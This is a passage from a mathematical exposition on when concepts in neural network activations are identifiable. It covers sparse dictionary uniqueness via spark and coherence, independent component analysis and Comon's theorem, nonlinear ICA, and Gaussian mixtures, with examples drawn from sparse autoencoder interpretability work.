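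Finally, assume that the amounts cannot be negative and that every allowed Q has positive density throughout the quadrant where c₁ and c₂ are both positive. A linear map now stays in 𝒯_Q only if it maps the quadrant onto itself. The map to cat+car and cat−car fails because a picture with one unit of cat and three of car would get −2 for cat−car. The map to (c₁ + c₂, c₂) produces no negative values, but it fails because its second value never exceeds its first, which leaves half of the quadrant empty. Any linear map of the quadrant onto itself must either keep its two edges in place or swap them, so it can only rescale the concepts by positive factors and possibly swap them. Cat and car are therefore identifiable up to order and units. This is also visible in the features, where the activation vectors fill a wedge whose edges are the directions g₁ and g₂.

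The argument extends to any number of concepts as long as their directions are linearly independent. An SAE usually has more atoms than the layer has coordinates, so its dictionary maps some different non-negative codes to the same vector. Uniqueness then requires another assumption, such as sparsity.

In this example, the restrictions on Q and K each ruled out some transitions. Restricting Q alone is not enough if the mixing can be any injective function of continuous concepts. Even if 𝒬 contains a single distribution, 𝒯_Q contains every transition that leaves this distribution unchanged. For independent standard normal concepts, these include all rotations, and a flexible mixing function can undo the rotation as its first step. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that any fixed prior, normal or not, leaves such an ambiguity unless the researcher observes something else about each input, such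 as a label.

Enough restrictions rule out even changes of order and units. Xi and Bloem-Reddy fix Q, assume as many concepts as coordinates, and require the mixing to be triangular, meaning that coordinate i of z depends only on the first i concepts and increases with the i-th. Transitions between two such mixing functions are also triangular, so the first concept must go through an increasing function that leaves its distribution unchanged. This function must map each point to one with the same share of probability below it, so if the density is positive everywhere, it can only be the identity. The same reasoning applies to each later concept, given the earlier ones, so the overlap contains only the identity.

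This theorem is as strong as one could want, but it is a poor basis for interpreting neural features. It would mean that the first neuron in the layer responds to only one concept, which is doubtful because so many neurons are polysemantic. The plausibility of the assumptions matters as much as the size of the overlap.

Between these extremes, weaker assumptions can give weaker conclusions. Kivva and colleagues assume that Q is a finite mixture of normal distributions and that K is a piecewise linear function, such as a ReLU network. Under suitable injectivity conditions, these assumptions determine the model up to an affine map (a linear map plus a shift). An additional condition on Q leaves only order, scale and shift undetermined.

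### What the test requires

The theorem requires separate assumptions about Q and K. Squires and Ravikumar conclude that it does not apply to the usual SAE encoders, because requiring a one-step encoder to recover the codes restricts Q and K jointly. We can still use part of the theorem by dropping the joint restriction and running the test on the resulting larger class. If M is unique in that class, it is also unique in the smaller one, which contains no additional models. If the test fails in the larger class, M may still be unique in the smaller one, because the alternative to M may violate the joint restriction.

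All distributions in 𝒬 must also share the same support, which is roughly the set of concept values that can occur. Otherwise P may leave parts of K undetermined. If b has probability zero in the two-by-two example, K could send b anywhere without changing the features. The researcher therefore has to decide in advance which combinations of concepts are possible. All models in the class must also have the same number of concepts, so the test cannot distinguish an account with one concept for cats from one with a separate concept for each breed.

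Finally, the class must contain the true model, and the data can sometimes show that it does not. If d concepts are mixed linearly without noise, and d is smaller than p, the activation vectors must lie in a d-dimensional subspace. Real activations outside that subspace refute the assumption. No model in the class then produces P, so there are no equivalent models to compare. Squires and Ravikumar leave this case open.

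A class can also lack the true model but contain another that produces P. Suppose that in reality, the amount of car in a picture is always at least half the amount of cat. The activation vectors still fill a wedge, but its edges are now g₂ and g₁ + g₂/2. Someone who assumes that the amounts fill the whole quadrant will take g₁ + g₂/2 as the direction for cat. The resulting model passes the intersection test, and because it fits P exactly, no amount of data on z would reveal the mistake.

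## Sparsity as the extra assumption

The wedge argument for cats and cars works only for linearly independent directions, and a layer with p coordinates can have at most p of those. To allow for superposition, researchers who train SAEs rely on sparsity instead. Sparsity can make both the codes and the dictionary unique, but only if the concepts occur in sufficiently varied combinations.

Squires and Ravikumar turn the assumption into a model class. The mixing is linear and noiseless,

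z = Gc,

where the dictionary G has p rows and d columns, and d is larger than p. Column gᵢ is the direction of concept i. The code c has at most s nonzero entries, with s smaller than d. Every set of up to s concepts must occur as an active set with positive probability. Within each active set, the amounts can have any distribution with a positive density, so they can be strongly correlated. The correlation that misled principal component analysis does no harm here, as long as cat and car each sometimes appear without the other.

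### When a code is unique

Suppose we know G. Whether z then determines c depends on the spark of G, the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. For example, the columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have a spark of 3, because no two are parallel but the third is the sum of the other two.

If the spark is greater than 2s, every z has at most one code. Suppose c and c′ both give z, so that G(c − c′) = 0. Each code has at most s nonzero entries, so c − c′ has at most 2s. If c − c′ were nonzero, 2s or fewer columns of G would be linearly dependent, which the spark rules out. So c = c′.

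The condition is also necessary. If some set of 2s or fewer columns of G is linearly dependent, then Gv = 0 for some nonzero vector v with at most 2s nonzero entries. We can write v = c − c′, where c and c′ each have at most s nonzero entries. Then Gc = Gc′, so c and c′ are different codes for the same z.

Any p + 1 vectors in a p-dimensional space are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most p + 1. It can therefore exceed 2s only if p is at least 2s. When p is that large, almost every matrix meets the condition, as Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) point out in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*. A layer with 4,096 coordinates could thus have unique codes with up to 2,048 active concepts.

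For example, the three columns above define three lines through the origin of a plane. If s = 1, every activation vector lies on one of these lines, and the line shows which concept is active, so two dimensions are enough for three concepts. If two concepts are active on every input, the activation vectors fill the plane, and the vector (2, 1) could be 2g₁ + g₂, g₁ + g₃ or 2g₃ − g₂. The dictionary can't be recovered either, because any three directions would fit the activation vectors, provided no two of them are parallel.

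A weaker result allows almost twice as many active concepts. If every set of s + 1 columns is independent, then almost every z has only one code. This condition requires only that p exceed s, and almost every matrix of that shape meets it. For example, with s = 2, four such directions in three-dimensional space form six pairs, and each pair spans a different plane. A vector in the plane of g₁ and g₂ has a second code only if it also lies in another of these planes, such as that of g₃ and g₄. But two different planes share only a line, and the vector has zero probability of falling on it. The same reasoning applies for larger s, because two different s-dimensional subspaces overlap in a subspace of lower dimension.

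Noise makes this result much less useful, because wrong combinations of concepts then only need to fit approximately. Suppose 1,000 concepts have random directions in three dimensions and two are active at a time. Each pair of directions spans a plane, which gives 499,500 planes. For a typical activation vector of length 1, about 500 of the wrong planes pass within 0.001 of it. If the noise is 0.1% of the vector's length, hundreds of wrong pairs fit about as well as the true pair. A spark above 2s does not fully prevent this, because it guarantees that different codes give different vectors, but not that the vectors are far apart.

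### From unique codes to a unique dictionary

In practice, nobody knows G. Suppose another dictionary G′, also with d columns and a spark above 2s, produces the same feature distribution from codes with at most s active concepts. Squires and Ravikumar state that G′ can then differ from G only in the order and scale of its columns. They adapt this result from a theorem that Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein published in 2006.

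In the proof, V_J is the subspace spanned by the columns of G in the active set J, and V′_J is the corresponding subspace for G′.

1. Take an active set J of size s. The activation vectors with this active set spread over the whole of V_J, which has s dimensions. If G′ also explains them, almost all of them must lie in one or another of the subspaces of G′, of which there are finitely many. Suppose that none of these contained V_J. Each would then share with V_J only a subspace of lower dimension, which has no volume inside V_J, just as a line has no area in a plane. Finitely many such subspaces have no volume between them, so they could not cover V_J. One subspace V′_J′ must therefore contain all of V_J, and since it has at most s dimensions, the two are equal.
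2. If a vector lies in both V_J and V_K, it has a code on J and a code on K. These must be the same code, because codes are unique, so only concepts that belong to both J and K are active. Hence V_J ∩ V_K = V_{J∩K}. Concept i is the only one that belongs to every active set of size s containing i. The subspaces of all these sets therefore have exactly one line in common, the line through gᵢ.
3. By step 1, this line is also the intersection of some subspaces of G′. By the reasoning of step 2, columns of G′ span that intersection, and since it is a line, a single column spans it. So gᵢ is a multiple of a column of G′. No two columns of G are parallel, so different concepts go with different columns.

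G′ is therefore G with its columns reordered and rescaled. Because codes are unique, the codes match in the same way.

Squires and Ravikumar give a shorter argument using the transition τ between the two models. They say in one line that τ must be linear because both dictionaries are linear and injective on sparse codes. Their conclusion is correct, but it needs the covering argument in step 1. Sparse codes do not form a linear space, since the sum of two codes with s active concepts can have 2s active concepts. Their one-line argument therefore doesn't rule out a τ that sends half of the codes on J to one active set and half to another, with a different rule for each.

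Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove a stronger version in which only G has to satisfy the spark condition. The rival can be any matrix with d columns, as long as each of its codes has at most s active concepts. This matters for SAEs because their training does not enforce a condition on the spark. They work with finite samples, so they use a counting argument instead of the volume argument. Suppose the number of sampled vectors with a given active set is s times the number of active sets the rival could use. Then at least s of those vectors must share an active set under the rival. If the amounts of the concepts vary suitably across these s vectors, the vectors determine the subspace.

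### Which active sets have to occur

The proof uses every active set of size s. With d = 65,536 and s = 32, there are about 5 × 10¹¹⁸ such sets, and the 8 billion activation vectors in the study by Bricken and colleagues could have included at most 8 billion of them. Sample size doesn't matter in the population setting, but the model class still requires every set to have positive probability. Any 32 concepts, however unrelated, would therefore have to occur together in some piece of text, which is hard to believe of a set that includes Arabic script, HTTP requests and DNA sequences.

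The proof can fail if some sets are missing. Suppose cat and car always occur together. Then every subspace that contains one of their directions also contains the other, so the intersection in step 2 is a plane instead of a line. The alternative concepts cat+car and cat−car fit just as well, with no more active concepts than before. This can happen even when the dependence goes only one way, as when the poodle concept never occurs without the dog concept.

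However, the intersections can isolate each direction without using every set. Garfinkle and Hillar require only that the active sets containing a given concept have nothing else in common, which they call the singleton intersection property. For example, we can write nine concepts in a square:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 9 |

If the active sets are the three rows and the three columns, concept 5 belongs to {4, 5, 6} and {2, 5, 8}, which share only 5. The same works for every other concept, so these six sets are enough and we don't need all 84 sets of size three. With 65,536 concepts in a 256 × 256 square, 512 active sets of 256 concepts each are enough. For smaller s, we can arrange the concepts in a circle and use every run of s neighbours. When s = 32, that takes 65,536 sets, a tiny fraction of the 5 × 10¹¹⁸ possible sets of that size.

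Garfinkle and Hillar prove that the dictionary is unique up to order and scale if such a collection of active sets occurs, with each concept in the same number of sets. Other active sets may occur as well. The columns in the union of any two sets from the collection must be linearly independent, a weaker condition than a spark above 2s. In their example, the dictionary has six directions in five dimensions, the coordinate axes e₁ to e₅ and the sum e₁ + e₃ + e₅. The sum is linearly dependent on e₁, e₃ and e₅, so the spark is 4, which is too low for s = 2. But if the six directions are placed on a circle in that order and the active sets are the pairs of neighbours, no two pairs together contain all four dependent directions, and the dictionary is still identifiable.

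Their guarantee for finite samples requires more data than anyone could collect. In the example with s = 32, it requires more than (s − 1) × 5 × 10¹¹⁸ vectors from each active set. This number comes from a worst-case count, and in their simulations of small cases, a small fraction of the corresponding number was usually enough.

The theorem also relaxes the requirement that all models have the same number of concepts. A dictionary needs at least d columns to fit, and one that fits with slightly more than d must still contain most of the true directions. Each extra column removes at most one true direction from this guarantee in the square arrangement, and up to 31 in the circular arrangement with s = 32.

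The bound s must also be correct. Suppose every picture shows a cat, a car or a boat, but never two, so the true s is 1. If a researcher allows two active concepts, the rival list of cat+car, cat−car and boat becomes admissible, because the first two can be combined to give a cat or a car. Garfinkle and Hillar avoid this problem by looking for the dictionary and codes with the fewest active concepts on average. In the example, the true list uses one concept per picture, while the rival uses two whenever there is a cat or a car. Garfinkle and Hillar prove that the solution is again unique up to order and scale, under similar conditions but with more data.

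A researcher can apply these theorems to a proposed solution without knowing beforehand which combinations the true concepts form. If a dictionary and its codes fit the activation vectors exactly and satisfy the theorems' conditions, every other solution of the same size and sparsity matches it up to order and scale. Garfinkle and Hillar caution that there is no known efficient way to check the conditions in general.

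### Dictionaries no larger than the layer

Uniqueness is much easier to obtain when d is at most p and the directions are linearly independent. Then z determines c no matter how many concepts are active, so s can be as high as d − 1. For each concept i, the other directions span a hyperplane that contains every activation vector from an input without concept i. These d hyperplanes determine the directions, so there is no need to consider every active set separately.

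Cohen and Gillis (2018), in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, show that on the order of d³/(d − s)² activation vectors are enough if they are well spread over the hyperplanes. When a fixed share of the entries in each code is zero, even 10 per cent, this number grows only in proportion to d.

Their examples show how the covering argument works with a finite sample. Take three concepts in three dimensions, two of them active at a time, so that the activation vectors lie in three planes. In cross-section, the planes become lines and the vectors become points. Suppose four points lie on one of the lines. Any other line passes through at most one of them, so three other lines cannot cover all four, and every solution must include this line. If three more points lie on a second line, every solution must include that line too, because the two remaining lines could otherwise cover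 at most two of the three points. Two further points then fix the third line. Nine vectors are therefore enough when their points are split 4, 3 and 2 among the lines.

Nine vectors, three on each of three lines, may not be enough to determine the lines. Cohen and Gillis construct an arrangement in which two different sets of three lines each cover all nine vectors, which refutes an earlier published theorem. Such an arrangement has probability zero if the vectors fall at random on their lines. It is still a reason for caution about the theorem of Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, which excludes such coincidences by assumption. Cohen and Gillis object that this essentially assumes uniqueness. Their objection doesn't apply in the population setting, because the amounts have positive density, which makes the coincidences irrelevant.

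*BLISS* (Poe, Tadipatri and colleagues, 2026) describes a later theorem by Hu and Huang that requires the codes to be spread out in a certain geometric sense and does not count zeros. The theorem identifies the true dictionary as the one with the smallest volume, given a limit on the total amount of each concept. Other dictionaries may fit the activation vectors equally well, so the theorem shows that the true dictionary is the best solution by a chosen criterion, not that it is the only explanation. Like the result of Cohen and Gillis, the theorem does not apply to superposition, where d is larger than p.

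### Checking a trained dictionary

For the larger dictionaries of SAEs, Squires and Ravikumar suggest training without a condition on the spark and checking afterwards whether it exceeds 2s. Computing the spark is NP-hard, so there is no known method that is fast for every large matrix. But there is a cheap lower bound that uses the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms:

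spark ≥ 1 + 1/μ.

To derive it, scale all atoms to length 1 and suppose that k of them are dependent, so that some weighted sum of them is zero. Let g₁ be the atom with the largest weight in absolute value. Dividing by that weight expresses g₁ as a combination of the other k − 1 atoms, with weights between −1 and 1. Taking the inner product of both sides with g₁ gives 1 on the left and at most (k − 1)μ on the right, so k is at least 1 + 1/μ.

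Codes are therefore certain to be unique if 1 + 1/μ > 2s, or equivalently if μ < 1/(2s − 1). Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) use this condition in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*. They note that it also makes the code easy to find, because the true code then has the smallest sum of absolute weights.

With p = 4,096 and d = 65,536, no dictionary can have a coherence below √((d − p)/(p(d − 1))), which is about 0.015. The table compares this ideal case with two others.

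| Dictionary | Coherence μ | 1 + 1/μ | Largest s certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible coherence | 0.015 | 67.1 | 33 |
| Random directions | about 0.1 | about 11 | 5 |
| One pair of atoms with cosine 0.9, the rest lower | 0.9 | 2.1 | 1 |

A single pair of similar atoms therefore makes the test almost useless, whatever the other 65,534 atoms are like. But codes that fail the test can still be unique. Random directions have a spark of 4,097 with probability one, so codes with up to 2,048 active concepts are unique, although the test guarantees this only for up to 5. A dictionary containing the pair with cosine 0.9 can have the same spark. The pair is more of a problem when the fit is inexact. Replacing one of the two atoms by the best multiple of the other leaves 19 per cent of its squared length unexplained, and an SAE with errors of that size could easily confuse them.

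The limit in the first row is close to half the square root of p, far below the p/2 that the spark allows. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, by Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), suggests a practical meaning for this gap. On the order of s·log(d/s) coordinates are enough to recover sparse codes if any decoding method is allowed, but the number must grow almost as fast as s² if a linear function of z has to recover each concept. The paper extends these results to decoders with an activation function and an offset, the form of the usual SAE encoder. Low coherence may therefore be a better guide to whether a one-step encoder can recover the codes than to whether the codes are unique.

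If a trained dictionary passes, Squires and Ravikumar conclude that it is identifiable among dictionaries that satisfy the spark condition. Hillar and Sommer's theorem extends this to all dictionaries with the same number of atoms and the same s, provided every active set occurs. The guarantee applies to the reconstructions ẑ, which the atoms and codes produce exactly. It applies to the neural features themselves only if the SAE reconstructs them without error.

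Hu and colleagues applied a softened version of the test to two Gemma 2 models and one Llama 3.1 model. They replaced the largest cosine and the largest number of active atoms with quantiles, and looked for the highest quantile at which the inequality still held. This quantile averaged 0.5 per cent for individual neurons, 68.2 per cent for the atoms of existing SAEs and about 99.8 per cent for SAEs they trained themselves. They also measured angles with an inner product adapted to the activations, which is a legitimate way to improve the bound because an invertible linear map of the neural features can change the coherence but not the spark. The quantiles are harder to defend, since a single pair of atoms outside the quantile can void the guarantee. The 99.8 per cent average also comes from activations on about 20,000 entity names, which probably contain far fewer combinations of concepts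 than ordinary text.

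## Independence as the extra assumption

We can assume that concepts vary independently, instead of limiting how many are active at once. The amount of cat in a picture then doesn't help predict the amount of car. Independent component analysis (ICA) is the study of what follows from this assumption. In *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, Forré (2026) illustrates the problem with two loudspeakers that play different pieces of music and two microphones that each record a mixture of both. The task is to recover the two pieces from the recordings alone.

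As before, z = Gc, but now the columns of G are linearly independent, so d is at most p and there is no superposition. Each concept can have any distribution, as long as its value varies. Units are arbitrary, so we can give every concept a variance of 1. All the concepts may be active (nonzero) on every input.

### Why Gaussian concepts can rotate

For the intersection test, we need the transitions that both assumptions allow. Linear mixing allows only transitions of the form c′ = Tc, where T is an invertible matrix. The covariance matrix of c is the identity matrix I, so the covariance matrix of c′ is TTᵀ. This must also equal I, because the new concepts are independent and have variance 1 too. T is therefore orthogonal, that is, a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

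Correlations cannot narrow down the choice of rotation, because c has the same covariance matrix after every rotation. *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) therefore presents ICA as an extension of principal component analysis, which makes the components uncorrelated but not necessarily independent.

As the earlier example of normally distributed, or Gaussian, concepts showed, the rest of P may not narrow it down either. The joint density of such concepts,

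(2π)^(−d/2) · exp(−‖c‖²/2),

depends only on the length of c, which rotations preserve.

### Darmois's theorem and Comon's result

Other distributions do not have this symmetry. Darmois proved that if two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, every variable with a nonzero weight in both sums must be Gaussian.

Comon's uniqueness result follows in a few steps, which Squires and Ravikumar adapt to their framework:

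1. Suppose c and c′ = Tc both have independent entries with variance 1, so that T is orthogonal.
2. If column k of T has nonzero entries in rows u and v, then c′ᵤ and c′ᵥ both contain cₖ. They are independent, so by Darmois's theorem cₖ is Gaussian.
3. T cannot have exactly one such column. Every other column would then have a single entry, 1 or −1, each in a different row. The remaining column must be perpendicular to all of them, so it could be nonzero only in the one row left over.
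4. So either at least two concepts are Gaussian, or every column of T has a single entry, 1 or −1.

The concepts are therefore identifiable up to order and sign if at most one of them is Gaussian. Squires and Ravikumar write that only the order is undetermined, which is slightly too strong, because replacing c₁ with −c₁ and g₁ with −g₁ changes neither z nor any of the assumptions. Forré's version of the theorem allows for the sign changes.

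The same steps show that if several concepts are Gaussian, they can be confused only with one another, and the other concepts remain identifiable. A second data distribution in which the Gaussian concepts have different variances can sometimes separate them too.

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, a 2023 review, gives a shorter proof for smooth densities that makes it easier to see why the Gaussian is special. The log density of independent concepts is a sum of functions of one variable each, so its matrix of second derivatives, D(c), is diagonal. If the concepts are still independent after a rotation T, the rotated matrix, TD(c)Tᵀ, must be diagonal too. If the diagonal entries of D(c) all differ at some point c, its eigenvectors are unique up to sign, so T can only reorder the concepts and flip their signs. A Gaussian concept with variance 1 has an entry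 of −1 everywhere, so two Gaussian concepts always have equal entries. If at most one concept is Gaussian, there is a point where all the entries differ.

Forré needs the condition on Gaussian concepts for only one of the two models being compared. So if we find an explanation with independent concepts, at most one of them Gaussian, there is no other independent explanation, even among models with more Gaussian concepts. We can also use P to refute independence. We transform the features linearly so that they are uncorrelated with variance 1, and then try every rotation. If no rotation produces independent coordinates, the model class is misspecified.

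### Two concepts with Laplace distributions

Let x and y be independent concepts with the density exp(−√2|x|)/√2. This is the Laplace distribution with variance 1, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal distribution. Now rotate by 45 degrees (with a reflection, which makes no difference here):

u = (x + y)/√2, v = (x − y)/√2.

These are the cat+car and cat−car of the earlier example, scaled to variance 1. They are uncorrelated. The joint density of x and y is ½ exp(−√2(|x| + |y|)), and |x| + |y| equals √2 times the larger of |u| and |v|, so the joint density of u and v is

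f(u, v) = ½ exp(−2 max(|u|, |v|)).

The dependence between u and v is strong. If they were independent, f would be a function of u times a function of v, and f(0, 0)·f(1, 1) would equal f(1, 0)·f(0, 1), but the first product is ¼e⁻² and the second is ¼e⁻⁴. About 2 per cent of inputs with u = 0 have |v| > 2, compared with about 43 per cent of inputs with u = 3.

A single coordinate is enough to detect the rotation. The excess kurtosis of a variable with mean 0 and variance 1 is the average of its fourth power minus 3. It is 0 for a normal variable and 3 for a Laplace variable. If x and y are independent Laplace variables with mean 0 and variance 1, the mixture w₁x + w₂y with w₁² + w₂² = 1 has excess kurtosis 3(w₁⁴ + w₂⁴), which falls to 1.5 at 45 degrees. The excess kurtosis is 3 only when one weight is zero, so the directions with the highest kurtosis are the concepts.

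Kurtosis is a convenient tool, but Comon's theorem doesn't depend on it. Forré gives the example of a variable that is 0 with probability 2/3 and takes two opposite values with probability 1/6 each. Its excess kurtosis is 0, although it is far from normal. The theorem covers concepts with this distribution, but a search for high kurtosis would miss them. Rare concepts have very high kurtosis. If the same variable were nonzero on only 0.13 per cent of inputs, the frequency of Arabic script in the study by Bricken and colleagues, its excess kurtosis would be about 766.

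### More concepts than coordinates

Assuming independence still helps identify the mixing under superposition. Eriksson and Koivunen (2004), in *Identifiability, separability, and uniqueness of linear ICA models*, extended Comon's conditions to a wider class of mixing. According to *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024), they showed that if no concept is Gaussian, the mixing is identifiable exactly when no two columns of G are parallel. This condition is much weaker than requiring G to have a spark above 2s. Forré proves a version in which P also determines the number of concepts and the features may contain Gaussian noise of unknown covariance.

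In the earlier example with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), sparsity could not determine the dictionary when two of the concepts were active on every input. But if the amounts of the three concepts are independent and non-Gaussian, P determines all three directions, even if every concept is always active.

But P does not determine how much of each concept a particular input contains. The vector (2, 1) is consistent with the concept values (2 − t, 1 − t, t) for every number t, so the concept extractor can only give probabilities along this line. We can still add a unit of the third concept by adding (1, 1) to z, but we cannot remove the concept because we do not know how much of it is there.

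A single Gaussian concept is harmless in Comon's theorem, but here it can also leave a concept's direction undetermined. Suppose the concept along (1, 1) is standard normal, and the concept along (1, 0) is the sum of a non-Gaussian part and an independent normal part with variance 3. The two normal contributions together have the covariance matrix with rows (4, 1) and (1, 1). A standard normal concept along (2, ½), together with independent normal variation of variance ¾ along (0, 1), gives the same matrix, so the Gaussian concept could lie along either (1, 1) or (2, ½).

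### Why nonlinear mixing destroys uniqueness

Independence is a much weaker assumption if the mixing can be any invertible function. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, show that there are then always infinitely many solutions. One construction takes two features z₁ and z₂ with a continuous joint density and defines

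w = F(z₂ | z₁),

the share of inputs with the same z₁ whose second feature is at most z₂. For every value of z₁, w is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it is independent of z₁. Where the density is positive, z₁ and w together also determine z₂. So z₁ and w are two independent concepts that explain the features perfectly.

In the Laplace example, suppose the features are u and v. The construction returns u as the first concept and, whenever |v| is at most |u|,

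w = ½ + v/(2|u| + 1)

as the second. The true concepts are x and y, yet u, which mixes them equally, passes as an independent concept. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this outcome absurd, since any observed variable could count as a concept.

Non-Gaussianity no longer helps, because a nonlinear function can turn any continuous concept into a standard normal variable. The resulting independent variables can again be rotated without changing their joint distribution. Converting the rotated variables back gives independent concepts with the original distributions, but each new concept can depend on all the old ones.

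This result became prominent in deep learning two decades later. Researchers were training generative networks to describe images with independent hidden variables, hoping these would correspond to properties such as shape and color. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved that independence alone could not guarantee this. They also trained more than 12,000 models and found that random seeds and training settings mattered more than the choice of method. The objection does not apply directly to SAEs, whose dictionaries are linear, but it means that a uniqueness claim based on independence depends just as much on the assumption that the layer combines its concepts linearly.

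### Concepts that co-occur and nest

Many familiar concepts are not independent. If the poodle concept never occurs without the dog concept, then "poodle without dog" has probability zero. If the two were independent, that probability would be the probability of poodle times the probability of no dog. If dogs appear in 2 per cent of pictures and poodles in 0.1 per cent, the correlation is about 0.22. Since ICA returns only uncorrelated concepts, its list cannot contain both dog and poodle. Concepts that exclude each other also violate independence, but the violation can be tiny. For example, two such scripts that each make up 0.13 per cent of tokens have a correlation of only −0.0013.

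It can still return a list that fits perfectly. Suppose a layer represents the amount of dog, c₁, along g₁ and the amount of animal, c₂, along g₂. The amount of animal is the amount of dog plus an independent amount e of other animals, so

z = c₁g₁ + (c₁ + e)g₂ = c₁(g₁ + g₂) + e·g₂.

If c₁ and e are not both Gaussian, the right-hand side is the only independent explanation. Its concepts are "dog" and "other animal", and "animal" is missing. Deleting "dog" in this explanation also removes the contribution of "dog" to "animal". This differs from the edit that the original concepts define, though some people may prefer it. No test of the fit or of independence would show the difference.

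The sparsity assumption also has trouble with this example, because "dog" never occurs without "animal". Unlike independence, though, it allows concepts to be correlated if they sometimes occur separately.

Strictly speaking, independence contradicts the assumption that at most s concepts are active at once. If each of the d concepts is sometimes active and all are independent, then all d are occasionally active together, which violates any limit s below d. In practice the conflict can be mild. If 65,536 concepts are each active independently with probability 1/2,048, the number of active concepts averages 32 and is between 21 and 43 on about 95 per cent of inputs. But no model satisfies the conditions of both uniqueness theorems exactly, so we can't simply combine their guarantees.

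### ICA on language model activations

*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) applied ICA to the language models GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, using a million activation vectors per layer. The method first makes the features uncorrelated and gives each one variance 1, which leaves only a rotation to find. It then looks for the rotation that makes the coordinates as non-Gaussian as possible.

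In all three models, the features were close to Gaussian along random directions, less so along the atoms of public SAEs, and least of all along the ICA directions. The layers therefore do not resemble the fully Gaussian case, in which ICA cannot distinguish one rotation from another. But this isn't evidence of independence, because ICA selects the most non-Gaussian rotation whether or not any rotation makes the coordinates independent.

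Liu and Han scale every activation vector to length 1 so that a few very long vectors do not dominate, but this step conflicts with the theory. Suppose the scaled vectors were an exact linear mixture of independent concepts. If we fix all the concepts but one, the squared length of the vector is a quadratic function of the remaining concept, so it can equal 1 for at most two values of that concept. Every concept would have to be two-valued, but the scores that Liu and Han obtain vary by degrees. Comon's theorem can therefore hold only approximately for these vectors. The scaling did make the method far more stable, raising the number of GPT-2 Small layers that met the usual convergence criterion from 2 to 8 out of 12.

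The components are nevertheless interpretable. Expert annotators gave confident labels to 127 of 150 randomly chosen components, and a second expert tested these labels on new prompts and fully supported 121 of them. The components were also useful for editing. When Liu and Han removed a few components or atoms linked to a topic, ICA reduced the evidence for that topic more selectively than the SAEs did, though this advantage disappeared as they removed more.

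ICA and SAEs find different sets of directions. For each ICA component, Liu and Han looked for the SAE atom with the most similar direction. In the labelled sample from each model, the median component had a cosine of 0.42 to 0.44 with its closest atom. In GPT-2 Small, a random direction would have a cosine of only about 0.15 with the closest of 30,000 random atoms, so the two methods find related structure, but 0.44 is still far from a match. ICA cannot return more components than the layer has coordinates, so under superposition it has to merge or omit some concepts. This limit and errors in the SAE atoms may each explain part of the disagreement.

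## Discrete concepts, noisy features and repeated measurements

The results on sparsity and independence mostly assume that the concepts determine z exactly, but noise does not always prevent identification. As we saw with the intersection test, independent Gaussian noise with a known covariance does not change what can be identified in the population setting, because the noise's characteristic function is never zero.

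We cannot undo every kind of noise. Noise with the density (1 − cos x)/(πx²) has a characteristic function that is zero whenever |t| > 1, so it erases all detail at those frequencies, and different noiseless distributions can produce the same P. Isolated zeros would not matter, because characteristic functions are continuous and we could fill in the missing values from those nearby. Even Gaussian noise is hard to undo with a finite sample. If its variance is 1, its characteristic function at t = 5 is about 1/268,000, so dividing by it magnifies any sampling error there about 268,000 times.

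If we don't know the noise level, we can count part of the noise as variation in a concept, as in the earlier example. We can't do this if the concept can take only finitely many values, because the reassigned noise would spread each value into a continuum.

### Why finite Gaussian mixtures are unique

We earlier used, without proof, the 1968 theorem of Yakowitz and Spragins that P determines the components of a finite Gaussian mixture (one for each concept value) and their weights. Squires and Ravikumar point out that this amounts to the linear independence of different normal distributions. In one dimension, we can prove it as follows.

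1. Suppose two finite mixtures have the same density. Subtract one from the other and combine any components they share. This gives a weighted sum of different normal densities that equals zero everywhere, with weights a₁, a₂ and so on.
2. Multiply by exp(tz) and integrate over z. For every t, the result is Σ aₖ exp(μₖt + σₖ²t²/2) = 0.
3. Pick the term with the largest variance or, if several tie, the one with the largest mean among them. As t grows, its exponential outgrows all the others. Dividing by it and letting t go to infinity leaves only its weight, which must therefore be zero.
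4. Remove that term and repeat until every weight is zero. Each component then has the same weight in both mixtures.

With more dimensions, we can project the features onto a single direction. Two different components have the same projection only for a set of directions with zero volume, so some direction keeps all the components distinct, and the same proof applies. P therefore determines the number of concept values, how common each one is and what features it produces, but not the names of the values.

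The proof depends on the components being normal. Suppose z is a single number whose distribution P is an equal mixture of two normal distributions with variance 1 and means −2 and 2. If components can have any shape, we can also cut P at zero and take "negative" and "positive" as the two concept values. Both descriptions reproduce P exactly, but at z = 0.5 the right-hand normal component has a probability of 88 per cent, while "positive" has a probability of 100 per cent. We could even cut P into a hundred slices or leave it whole, so the number of concept values is not determined either. Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2021), in *Learning latent causal graphs via mixture oracles*, list other assumptions that prevent this, including gamma distributions and components of any shape that are sufficiently well separated.

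### Four clusters, one concept or two

The mixture theorem identifies the clusters but not how they correspond to concepts. Suppose the activation vectors form four clusters. They could come from two binary concepts, cat and car, with one cluster for each combination, or from a single concept with four values, such as the type of scene. The four probabilities and the four normal distributions are the same in both cases, so P is the same too.

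Even if we insist on two binary concepts, there are three possible pairs:

| Cluster | Cat | Car | Exactly one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | no | no | no |
| Cat only | yes | no | yes |
| Car only | no | yes | yes |
| Both | yes | yes | no |

Any two of the three columns are enough to identify the row, but which two we choose matters for steering. Suppose we start in the "both" cluster and switch "cat" off while keeping the other concept fixed. We end up in "car only" if the other concept is "car", but in "neither" if it is "exactly one of them".

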